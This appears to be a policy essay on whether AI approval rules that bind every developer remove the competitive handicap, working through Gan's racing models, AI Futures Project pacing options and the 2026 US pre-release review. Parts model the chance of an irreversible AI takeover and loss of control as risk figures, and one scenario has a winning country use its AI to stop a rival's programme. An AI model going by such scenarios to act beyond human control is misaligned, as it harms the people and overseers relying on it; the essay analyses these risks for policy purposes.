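# Binding every developer: do universal AI approval rules remove the competitive handicap?

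## The handicap objection and the reply that everyone is bound

An approval rule for artificial intelligence (AI) requires a developer to get another party's consent before it trains, releases or changes an AI system. Regulators have long applied such rules to medicines and aircraft. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has asked for one that would bind his own company. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes as its model the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block or reverse a release. He went further in a November 2026 essay on principles for AI legislation. According to a hostile summary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026),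 the government could also block a model's training and its use inside the company.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would require a government review of AI models but not government approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of the day) before release. The center could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed. Reviews are still relevant to the handicap objection because they too can make a developer wait.

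### The objection

Critics object to the waiting that approval rules would require, and they began doing so before anyone had drafted the present proposals. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who wanted to hold off on rules until something bad happened because they would slow everybody down while China carried on. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed licences for some AI models before the American Senate in 2023. Two years later, he told senators that prior government approval would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). At the same hearing, he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). President Trump has opposed slowing down at all because "whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, sets beside Amodei's own worry about helping China.

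Put in steps, the objection runs:

1. A developer that needs approval must wait for it, or stop work until it comes.
2. Rivals that need no approval spend the same weeks building and selling.
3. Each approval therefore costs the developer ground. (This is the competitive handicap.)
4. Ground lost in AI is hard to win back, and a great deal depends on who holds it.
5. So a country that cares about its developers' position should not require approval.

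Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy that follows from this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation a lot, and that the speed gained by dropping the rules makes a country safer on balance. Against the first, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This weakens the claim that a burst of speed brings dominance. But a developer facing a long approval still has reason to worry, because a few months of waiting can use up a short lead.

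### The reply

The usual answer to all this is also short:

1. The handicap is a difference: one developer waits and another does not.
2. A common rule, meaning one rule that binds every competitor in a stated group, makes all of them wait alike.
3. So no member of the group loses ground to another member.

Amodei (2026) relies on this reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he proposes that developers limit capability growth to a pace that safety work can match. He writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

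*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains a formal argument for the commercial half of that claim. It models three companies racing for one commercial prize. Each company hurries because it prefers money sooner, bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and improves its odds of winning by moving faster. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, and the industry gets much less safety than if the same restraint bound everyone. A restraint that delays all three equally leaves their odds of winning unchanged.

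In Gan's model, a racing company would accept one more month of delay in return for an 8.3 percent cut in cumulative catastrophe hazard. Impatience and the shared danger account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, and the contest accounts for the rest. This split is assumed, not measured, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their computing power into research. But if the contest is anywhere near that important, a rule that removes it removes most of a company's reason to fear waiting.

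The reply is therefore valid only for members of the group. If the group is "American frontier developers", Anthropic does not fall behind OpenAI, but a Chinese company may gain on both. The second half of Amodei's claim, about the American lead, needs support beyond the common rule. Either the lead must be long enough that the US can give up some of it, or other measures must hold the follower back. Amodei does ask for such measures, including chip export controls. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says of the companies, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others", and then says the same of countries. It also notes Amodei's admission that democracies feel they must keep a lead over China, which limits how much they can slow down.

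A rule's coverage is the set of developers, models and uses it binds. An unbound competitor is a rival outside that coverage, whether because the law never applied to it, the law exempted it, or regulators failed to notice its breach. The residual gap is any advantage these rivals keep once everyone covered is waiting for approval.

### What a common rule leaves in place

Even among the developers it binds, a common rule removes only the relative cost of falling behind other developers. Each developer still bears the absolute cost, whatever the others do: testers, paperwork, computing power for evaluations, and delayed revenue. Customers bear part of it too, since they wait longer for a better product.

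Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tries to estimate the size of the handicap. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, run on perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might pay $25 million for similar work, against $25 billion or more to train a flagship model. People inside the companies suggested a figure ten times higher once complexity, staff and delay were included, or about 1 percent of training cost, and later rules might add another 1 percent. If the United States started with ten times China's computing power, it would end with the equivalent of 9.8 times. The estimate covers disclosure and testing laws such as California's SB 53, which don't require developers to get permission. Approval rules would add the time spent waiting for a decision.

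The same compliance cost also burdens small developers more than large ones. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a $250 million one. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a firm accepts a constraint and then has the state extend it to competitors who had not. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the related complaint that only rich incumbents could meet such rules. Both are polemics, and neither measures the effect, but the reasoning holds for any cost that is not lower for smaller firms. Legislators can exempt small firms by setting a threshold of computing power or revenue, but this leaves a few more competitors unbound.

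### Delaying a release and stopping the work

The length of an approval review matters less than which work has to stop during it. If engineers can work on the next model while a finished one is under review, each model reaches customers late by the length of the review, and the delay does not grow. If the rule also stops the engineers, the next model starts late, and the delay grows with each review.

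Suppose a common rule binds two equally advanced firms, A and B, while firm C is outside the rule and 180 days behind. Progress is counted in days of work at A's normal speed, C always works at that speed, and each firm sells a model as soon as it is allowed to. Thirty days is a realistic length for a release review, since the voluntary American scheme may give officials access to a model for up to that long, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

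| Rule on A and B | A against B | A's lead over C in development | A's head start over C with customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | level | 180 days | 180 days |
| 30-day release review | level | 180 days | 150 days |
| 90-day release review | level | 180 days | 90 days |
| Three 90-day stops to development | level | C leads by 90 days | C leads by 90 days |

The 30-day review shortens A and B's time alone on the market by a sixth, and the 90-day review shortens it by half. Neither review brings C closer in the laboratory, and repeating the review for each new model changes nothing in the table. The three stops add up to 270 days. C catches up at the end of the second and is 90 days ahead at the end of the third. A and B stay level with each other throughout, so the reply that everyone is bound holds between them.

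The weakest assumption is that C would keep its speed. Followers learn from leaders by copying their published methods and by training on the outputs of stronger models, which engineers call distillation. For this reason, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* distinguishes the lead from the catch-up time. The lead is how many months ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and the group estimates America's lead over China at four to eight months. The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped, which the group estimates at about a year.

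Suppose C is in that position and needs 365 days to make up 180. After three stops it has made up about 133, leaving A and B about 47 days ahead. The estimate is a judgement by a group that favours pacing, but the mechanism is plausible, and in this example it determines whether the bound firms keep their lead. A rival can also speed up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a two-player model in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. If C worked 50% faster than normal during the stops, it would catch up after only 120 days of them.

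The two kinds of delay are also less distinct than they look in the table. AI companies now use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a rule that keeps a finished model from the company's own researchers, as the November proposal would allow, slows development even though it looks like a hold on deployment. Companies also choose to delay their own work. Hot Air reports that Anthropic has put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. In the example, a delay of exactly six weeks would shorten a firm's lead over C by at most 42 days, since other research presumably continues, and a longer delay could shorten it more. Without a common rule, the firm could lose as much ground to B.

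### Who stays outside, and what they might win

When politicians talk about competitors that the rules wouldn't bind, they usually mean foreign firms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the best known are Chinese. Open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, though that is only one platform. They need separate treatment because a government can block a foreign company's service in its territory but cannot recall files that people have already copied.

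State programmes are the hardest to observe. A military or intelligence laboratory may be exempt from a law written for companies, or its government may hide it. Under an agreement between countries, a hidden programme is also the obvious way to achieve breakout, in which a party advances after promising to hold back.

The bound developers may lose different things to these rivals, including sales. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told senators in 2025 that the winner of the race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. A company can lose customers just by releasing late.

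A technological or military lead may be at stake. Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, and Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. A release review does little harm to such a lead, because a government can arrange to use a model before the public can buy it. Repeated stops to development could do a lot of harm.

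The handicap may also reduce safety if it lets a careless developer reach advanced AI first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which builds a formal model of catch-up, treats a follower that does not pace itself as a separate source of global catastrophe. On this view, an approval rule can reduce the danger from the firms it binds but raise the chance that a less careful developer gets there before them. The objection therefore matters even to people who care only about safety.

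### How a rule attaches

Which rivals a rule leaves out depends a good deal on the criterion it uses. It can cover developers based on where they are located, as in Amodei's preferred instrument, regulation of all American frontier companies. An American company would then have to wait before selling in any market, whether at home or in Brazil, while a Chinese company would not have to wait even in the United States.

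A rule can instead apply wherever the product is sold, as product-safety law usually does. Foreign and domestic sellers then both have to wait for approval in that market, so the rule doesn't put the domestic firm at a disadvantage there. Neither needs approval under this rule to sell in third countries. But a rule on sales doesn't cover training, and a model that people download for free may have no seller to hold responsible.

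A rule can also bind only those who sign it, as a treaty does. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 binds the six companies that signed it, and Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. An agreement can apply across borders where a statute cannot, but the signatories must want it, comply with it and be able to check whether the others do. Amodei would make signing attractive through a coalition of democracies whose members share advanced chips and deny them to countries outside.

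So the reply needs testing against the same questions in each case. Who does the rule bind, and which competitors does it leave out? How far behind are those competitors, and how quickly would they catch up if the leaders stopped? How long is the delay, and does it hold back the release or the development work itself? If a competitor outside the rule does catch up, does that mean lost sales, a lost lead, or less safety?

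## A common rule for American labs with a foreign rival outside it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety where that fraction exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities,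 the risk rises to 67 percent, because the leader takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close. In the 50 percent case, a rule that made both teams choose s = 1 would remove the risk and still leave each with an even chance of winning, but the model doesn't include a third team outside the rule.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when such a rule is worth having. In their model, a careful developer pays a cost and works at speed 1. A careless developer works at a higher speed s but has probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays better. In a short race for a large prize, developers as a group do better by being careful when p is above 1 − 1/s, but copying leads them to be careful only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If carelessness makes a developer 50 percent faster, those thresholds are 33 and 78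 percent. Between the two thresholds, developers are careless even though they would all gain if everyone were careful, so a rule helps. Above 78 percent, developers are careful anyway. Below 33 percent, a rule makes them worse off on average, as it also can in very long races. The model counts only the developers' average payoff, so harm to bystanders would strengthen the case for a rule.

### A proposal to slow every American company

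The AI Futures Project, which wrote its rules for American companies alone, couldn't leave the foreign rival out. It is the nonprofit behind a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, and in July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That plan relied on an agreement with China. In August the AI Futures Project followed it with tentative domestic proposals, which its staff put together in about a week, just after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for pacing. The group offers four options:

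1. A pause. Companies stop improving their most capable models, including the ones they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Compute floors. Companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
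3. A model lag. For AI research, companies use only models that finished training some months ago, perhaps nine.
4. A risk ceiling. Outside assessors with the access of an employee estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government caps it, for example at 1 percent a month.

All four are common rules for American frontier developers. Only the risk ceiling resembles an approval rule, because under it a company's permission to continue depends on someone else's judgement of its safety. The group considers it the best of the four if officials run it well, and the hardest to run. The pause is a stopgap until one of the others is ready.

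The compute floors would be enforced in an unusual way. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share for capability research would pay for the computing power and then give its competitors the results.

The group would start aggressive pacing at roughly the Automated Coder, its name for the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Staff members' median dates for this point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to begin pacing sooner. In their example, companies racing at full speed would need 18 months to get from there to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover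 along the way at 75 percent, and guess that a risk ceiling could reduce it to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. They note that this is very lax by the standards of aviation, which Amodei took as his model. The Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Why each company races

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned that example into a model of three American companies. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and the total doubles every six months. A racing company uses 50 percent for capability and 5 percent for safety. Progress depends on the square root of research computing power, so a large cut causes a proportionally smaller delay. A company that halves its capability share to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months rather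 than 18.

Delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan measures the total danger as a cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to H = 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months of a full-speed race.

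A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. Arriving first helps a company win the commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Whether a company will accept one more month of delay then depends on a short calculation:

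1. Let V be the cut in cumulative hazard if all N companies delay by a month. A company that delays alone secures only V/N, because the others carry on.
2. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), because it gets paid later.
3. It also costs the company some chance of the prize, worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ (0.075) measures how much a month's head start matters and π (one half) is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain.
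4. So it delays only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. For three companies that is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent.

At a 75 percent risk, cutting the cumulative hazard by 0.083 lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A racing company would refuse a month's delay that lowered it by any less.

A common rule removes the contest term, and each month of delay then secures all of V instead of a third of it. Companies under the rule would gain from further delay until another month saved only r, or 0.25 percent.

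| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company nearly stops, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and about 20 | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 20-month figure is not in Gan's results but follows from the formula for arrival dates. All four rows assume that 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research. If every company devoted 25 percent to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the common rule.

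The common rule in the last row is much stricter than an approval rule with a waiting period. It almost stops capability research for nearly six years. Gan assumes that the companies' computing power doubles every six months, so it grows about 2,900-fold in that time. Gan admits that slowing down could change how much companies invest in computing power, and investors might well refuse to fund that much growth without better models to sell. The row that limits the delay to 12 months is closer to anything a government has discussed. It removes 28 points of risk, compared with 69 for the unlimited rule.

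The number of companies also matters. Two racing companies would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four would spend the maximum of 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk.

The companies in Gan's account respond to danger, though too weakly. In the bleaker account of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the advantage of winning makes rivals deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. If that is right, fear of disaster will never slow a company down by itself, and the case for binding its rivals is stronger.

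### What one company can do alone

Gan also estimates how little restraint by one company achieves. If one company cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The industry's risk falls by 27 percent as much as it would if every company were bound to the same limit. Milder restraint by one company achieves a similar share. If one company cuts to 5 percent, the industry's risk falls to 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three did the same. If it cuts to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent.

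Gan's formulas also imply the size of the competitive handicap in this model. The company that nearly stops finishes about 49 months behind its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to roughly one in eighty. The company that cuts to 5 percent finishes about 14 months behind, and its chance drops to about 15 percent. A company with a normal interest in survival wouldn't make either cut voluntarily.

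Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The model would predict that condition, because a company with a long lead can pause without losing the prize. However, one company's decision doesn't confirm the size of the effect.

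In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Admitting evaluators does little to weaken a company's competitive position, while slowing down weakens it a lot, so it makes sense that Amodei wants companies to slow down together.

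The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed later that month, also concerns inspection rather than speed. Each signatory promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord acknowledges that Congress might later make these steps law, which would still let each company choose its own pace.

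Gan estimates how much the audits could achieve alone. If they led every signatory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, speed would be less dangerous, so racing companies would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the larger safety share allows. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. An accord on speed would do more, but it would need policing, since a company that secretly sped up would still improve its odds in the race. It could also conflict with antitrust law, which already casts some doubt on the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards.

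Gan finds one other way to end the domestic race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research adds. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being required to. But this version of the model leaves out foreign companies, which would also read the findings.

### Catching up with a leader that stops

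The AI Futures Project gives several answers to the worry about China. China may choose to regulate too, or may agree to do so later. Chinese companies learn so much from American ones that slowing the American companies would slow China too. American companies guard their models poorly against foreign governments, so racing to superhuman AI could give it to China almost immediately. Pacing while security improves might even leave the United States with a longer lead. If Chinese dominance became imminent, American companies could speed up again. The group concludes that domestic pacing alone can gain at most a year or so.

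Gan's second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, is mainly about an agreement between two countries, but it begins with the case in which only the leader slows. It contains a formula for how long the leader can stop before the follower draws level. Three quantities go into it. G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader (diffusion). The derivation goes like this:

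1. Once the leader has stopped, the remaining gap g shrinks each month by a + δg. The follower's own research contributes the same amount every month. Diffusion contributes less and less, because there is less left to copy.
2. After t months, the remaining gap is (G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
3. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a.

The ratio u is the follower's rate of progress from copying divided by its rate of progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, copying contributes four times as much.

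The formula requires u and δ, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates them from the lead and the catch-up time. Before the stop, a follower keeping pace was moving at speed a + δG, so the leader was G/(a + δG) months ahead. The catch-up time divided by this lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. With a lead of six months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and a catch-up time of twelve months, the ratio is 2, so u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13. At these values, copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress.

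On these numbers, the follower would need more than 29 months to close the gap through its own research alone, or six months if copying continued at its initial rate. Because the copying fades, it takes twelve months. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months, but by then it is moving at less than half its original speed, and it needs another six months to close the remaining 31 percent.

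The fading also changes the result for firms A and B, which stopped development for 270 days with C 180 days behind. Spreading C's catch-up evenly over a year left A and B about 47 days ahead. On Gan's curve, C gains fastest at the start, so A and B end up only about 22 days ahead if they take all the stops back to back. If they work at normal speed between stops, they regain some of the lead each time, because a follower that relies on copying falls behind again once the gap is small.

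### How far the leader can slow down

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. Suppose it moves at a steady speed ν. Each month the gap grows by ν and shrinks by a + δg, so it settles at (ν − a)/δ. The overtaking threshold is ν = a. At or above that speed, the follower never overtakes. Below it, the follower eventually does, unless the leader finishes first. In the example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's normal speed, so American companies could slow by up to four fifths and stay in front. At that limit, their lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving them no time to react if the follower sped up.

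The full model in *Agreements Have a Clock* allows computing power to grow and makes research more productive as AI improves. In this model, the leader must spend at least about 0.86 percent of its computing power on research to keep its lead. If it spends only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Under the common rule that suits the American companies best when they have no foreign rival, the share is 0.06 percent, and the leader loses its lead after about 13.6 months. So the United States can't achieve the 69-month slowdown and the 6 percent risk that goes with it by itself while a follower keeps racing.

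Gan then finds that the best constant research share for the whole American industry, subject to keeping the lead, is 2.5 percent. It lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent in an open race to 57 percent. Of those 57 points, 33 come from the foreign follower, which the rule doesn't bind.

A government can also make more room for a common rule by slowing the follower. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion to it by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip export controls might, lengthens catch-up to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion through better security lengthens it to 14.9. Both measures help, but neither extends catch-up to several years.

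### The four options with the follower still racing

Gan tests rules very close to the AI Futures Project's four options against a follower that continues at full speed. The compute floors match the group's figures exactly. The catch-up time in the table is the shortest the leader has at any point.

| Rule on the leader | Chance of catastrophe anywhere | Part that comes from the follower | Shortest catch-up time, in months | Chance of catastrophe if both countries run to completion |
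| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 13 points | 9.9 | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 0 | 94% |
| Compute floors (5% capability, 25% safety) | 41% | 31 points | 4.5 | 86% |
| Model lag | 87% | 36 points | 3.9 | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 1.5 | 99% |

The model lag and the risk ceiling make the world more dangerous than no rule at all, although they lower the leader's own risk when Gan considers it alone, from 75 percent to 68 percent with the lag and 65 percent with the ceiling. Both slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then catches up at high capability, and two dangerous programmes run for longer. The compute floors slow progress throughout, so they use up much of the lead early, when losing it adds less risk.

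The AI Futures Project prefers the opposite timing. It criticises fixed shares of computing power because they gain most of their extra time at low capability levels, and it wants the slowdown late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Late months are worth more if the leader has no rival at that stage, but Gan's result concerns a leader with a rival. The group acknowledges that time at lower capability levels may be better if companies can't stop rivals from stealing or copying their models.

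Gan's ceiling is also cruder than the AI Futures Project's. It holds the leader's monthly hazard at a fixed level whatever the follower does, whereas the group would set a ceiling the United States could sustain by itself and relax it if China accelerated. Loosening the ceiling as the follower approached would shorten the time it spends level with the leader, but would also protect less in the months that matter most to the group.

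The harm from the lag and the ceiling also depends on when the danger ends. In the second column, Gan assumes that the first country to reach the end of the race removes the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other's programme. This is a large assumption, and it makes winning quickly a safety measure, so anything that delays the winner late in the race looks bad. In the last column, each country's danger lasts until it finishes its own race. The ceiling then makes no visible difference (99 percent with or without it) and the lag helps slightly. Domestic pacing no longer raises global risk, but it hardly lowers it. Even the pause, the best rule in the second column, leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe.

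Under that second assumption, the follower's safety matters more than the leader's speed. Gan takes a version of the compute floors with 7.7 percent for capability and 25 percent for safety, which leaves a 90 percent risk. The risk falls to 51 percent if the follower learns as much from its own safety research as the leader does, or to 35 percent if the follower learns at its original rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This is a point in favour of the group's demand that companies publish their safety research. The group proposed publication to catch cheats, but it would also make the findings available to foreign developers, who may or may not use them.

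### How much weight the figures can bear

Almost all of Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent, the 40 percent, the lead and the catch-up time. The group offered these judgements as examples, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan's results therefore show what follows from the group's guesses, and agreement between the two is not independent evidence for those guesses.

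The foreign half of the argument depends most on diffusion, the share of a follower's progress that comes from copying. Gan infers it from the ratio of the lead to the catch-up time, and the result varies widely within the group's own range. With a catch-up time of twelve months, copying supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. If copying supplied about 41 percent, a follower six months behind would need 7.6 months to catch up in the full model, and with no copying it would need six. If Chinese developers turned out to do most of their own research, the room for pacing would therefore shrink by up to half, even if the measured lead stayed the same. Measurements of how far Chinese models lag can't determine the share of copying by themselves, because they don't show what causes the lag.

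Gan also reports using Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for having checked all of it. The catch-up formula is easy to confirm by hand, but the tables of catastrophe probabilities come from simulations and can't be checked that way. Since Anthropic has a stake in the argument about pacing, an independent replication would be useful.

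Gan finds that doubling the length of a full-speed race to 36 months changes little in the model of American companies, where the common rule still cuts the risk from 75 to about 4 percent. The longer race matters more with a foreign follower, where the leader's best pause leaves a 49 percent global risk instead of 29. If the race is shorter than about 13 months, the original calibration fails because no strength of the commercial contest makes companies settle on a 50 percent research share. With the contest kept at its original strength, companies race even harder, and most of the gap between racing and a common rule remains.

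How much of the racing is due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it when companies already bear the full danger of their own research closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. This split matters little for the effect of a common rule, which removes both causes, but it matters for weaker remedies, such as sharing the prize, that remove only one.

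The results depend most on the assumed level of danger. When Gan reruns the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. A racing company accepts a month's delay in return for a hazard cut of 1.7 percent instead of 8.3, and the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, the calibration fails again, because discounting and the shared danger would make companies race at the assumed speed even without a prize.

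Surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so the comparable figure should be higher. But someone who put the danger of such a race at 5 percent would find little reason in the model for a slowdown. At racing speed, an extra month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.31 percent, barely more than the 0.25 percent at which even a rule binding every American company would stop slowing them. The foreign follower would still gain on them at the same rate, since the catch-up formula doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

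## The American pre-release review of 2026

The argument that American companies must stay ahead of a foreign rival also shaped the White House's 2026 plan for the government to review frontier models before release. The plan was a response to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies so they could fix their own systems first. No rule required other companies with such a model to be as careful.

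### A licensing idea and a voluntary draft

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the administration would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him and said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about AI's extreme risks, 87 percent wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

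On 8 May, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a case against approval, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026). Lyons argues that a regulator can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, while a language model meets a nearly endless range of inputs and surprises even its developers. In Lyons's view, a government certificate would therefore give false security. Lyons also expects incumbents to absorb the compliance costs much more easily than start-ups, and adds that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos and acted on it without a mandate, and that lawsuits would push other companies to do the same.

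Lyons objects to burdens that remain when every company bears them, so a common rule doesn't answer the objection, and China hardly comes into it. The better answer is that officials were worried about one fairly measurable skill. Testers can find out whether a model breaks into a test network, even though they can't certify that it is safe in general. Anthropic's restraint is also little evidence of what a company in a weaker position would do.

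By the third week of May, officials had settled on something much milder than licensing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the leaked draft in full. It would have let a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
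2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. Help the government choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Clause 3(c) added that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The draft therefore set out a voluntary review with no power to refuse a release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days as mandatory, but the leaked text contradicts this.

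### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order at a ceremony on 21 May. The White House called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and said, "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

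Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's AI adviser, had all phoned Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, that a voluntary scheme could work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the draft.

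China was the public reason for the cancellation, but there may have been others. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". According to Gizmodo, Politico reported that some chief executives had planned to send deputies to the ceremony.

The China argument is also harder to make against a voluntary review than against a compulsory one, because a company that feared losing ground to a Chinese rival could have declined to take part. The argument works only if companies would feel unable to refuse or the government would later make the review compulsory. Sacks made both claims, and both are plausible.

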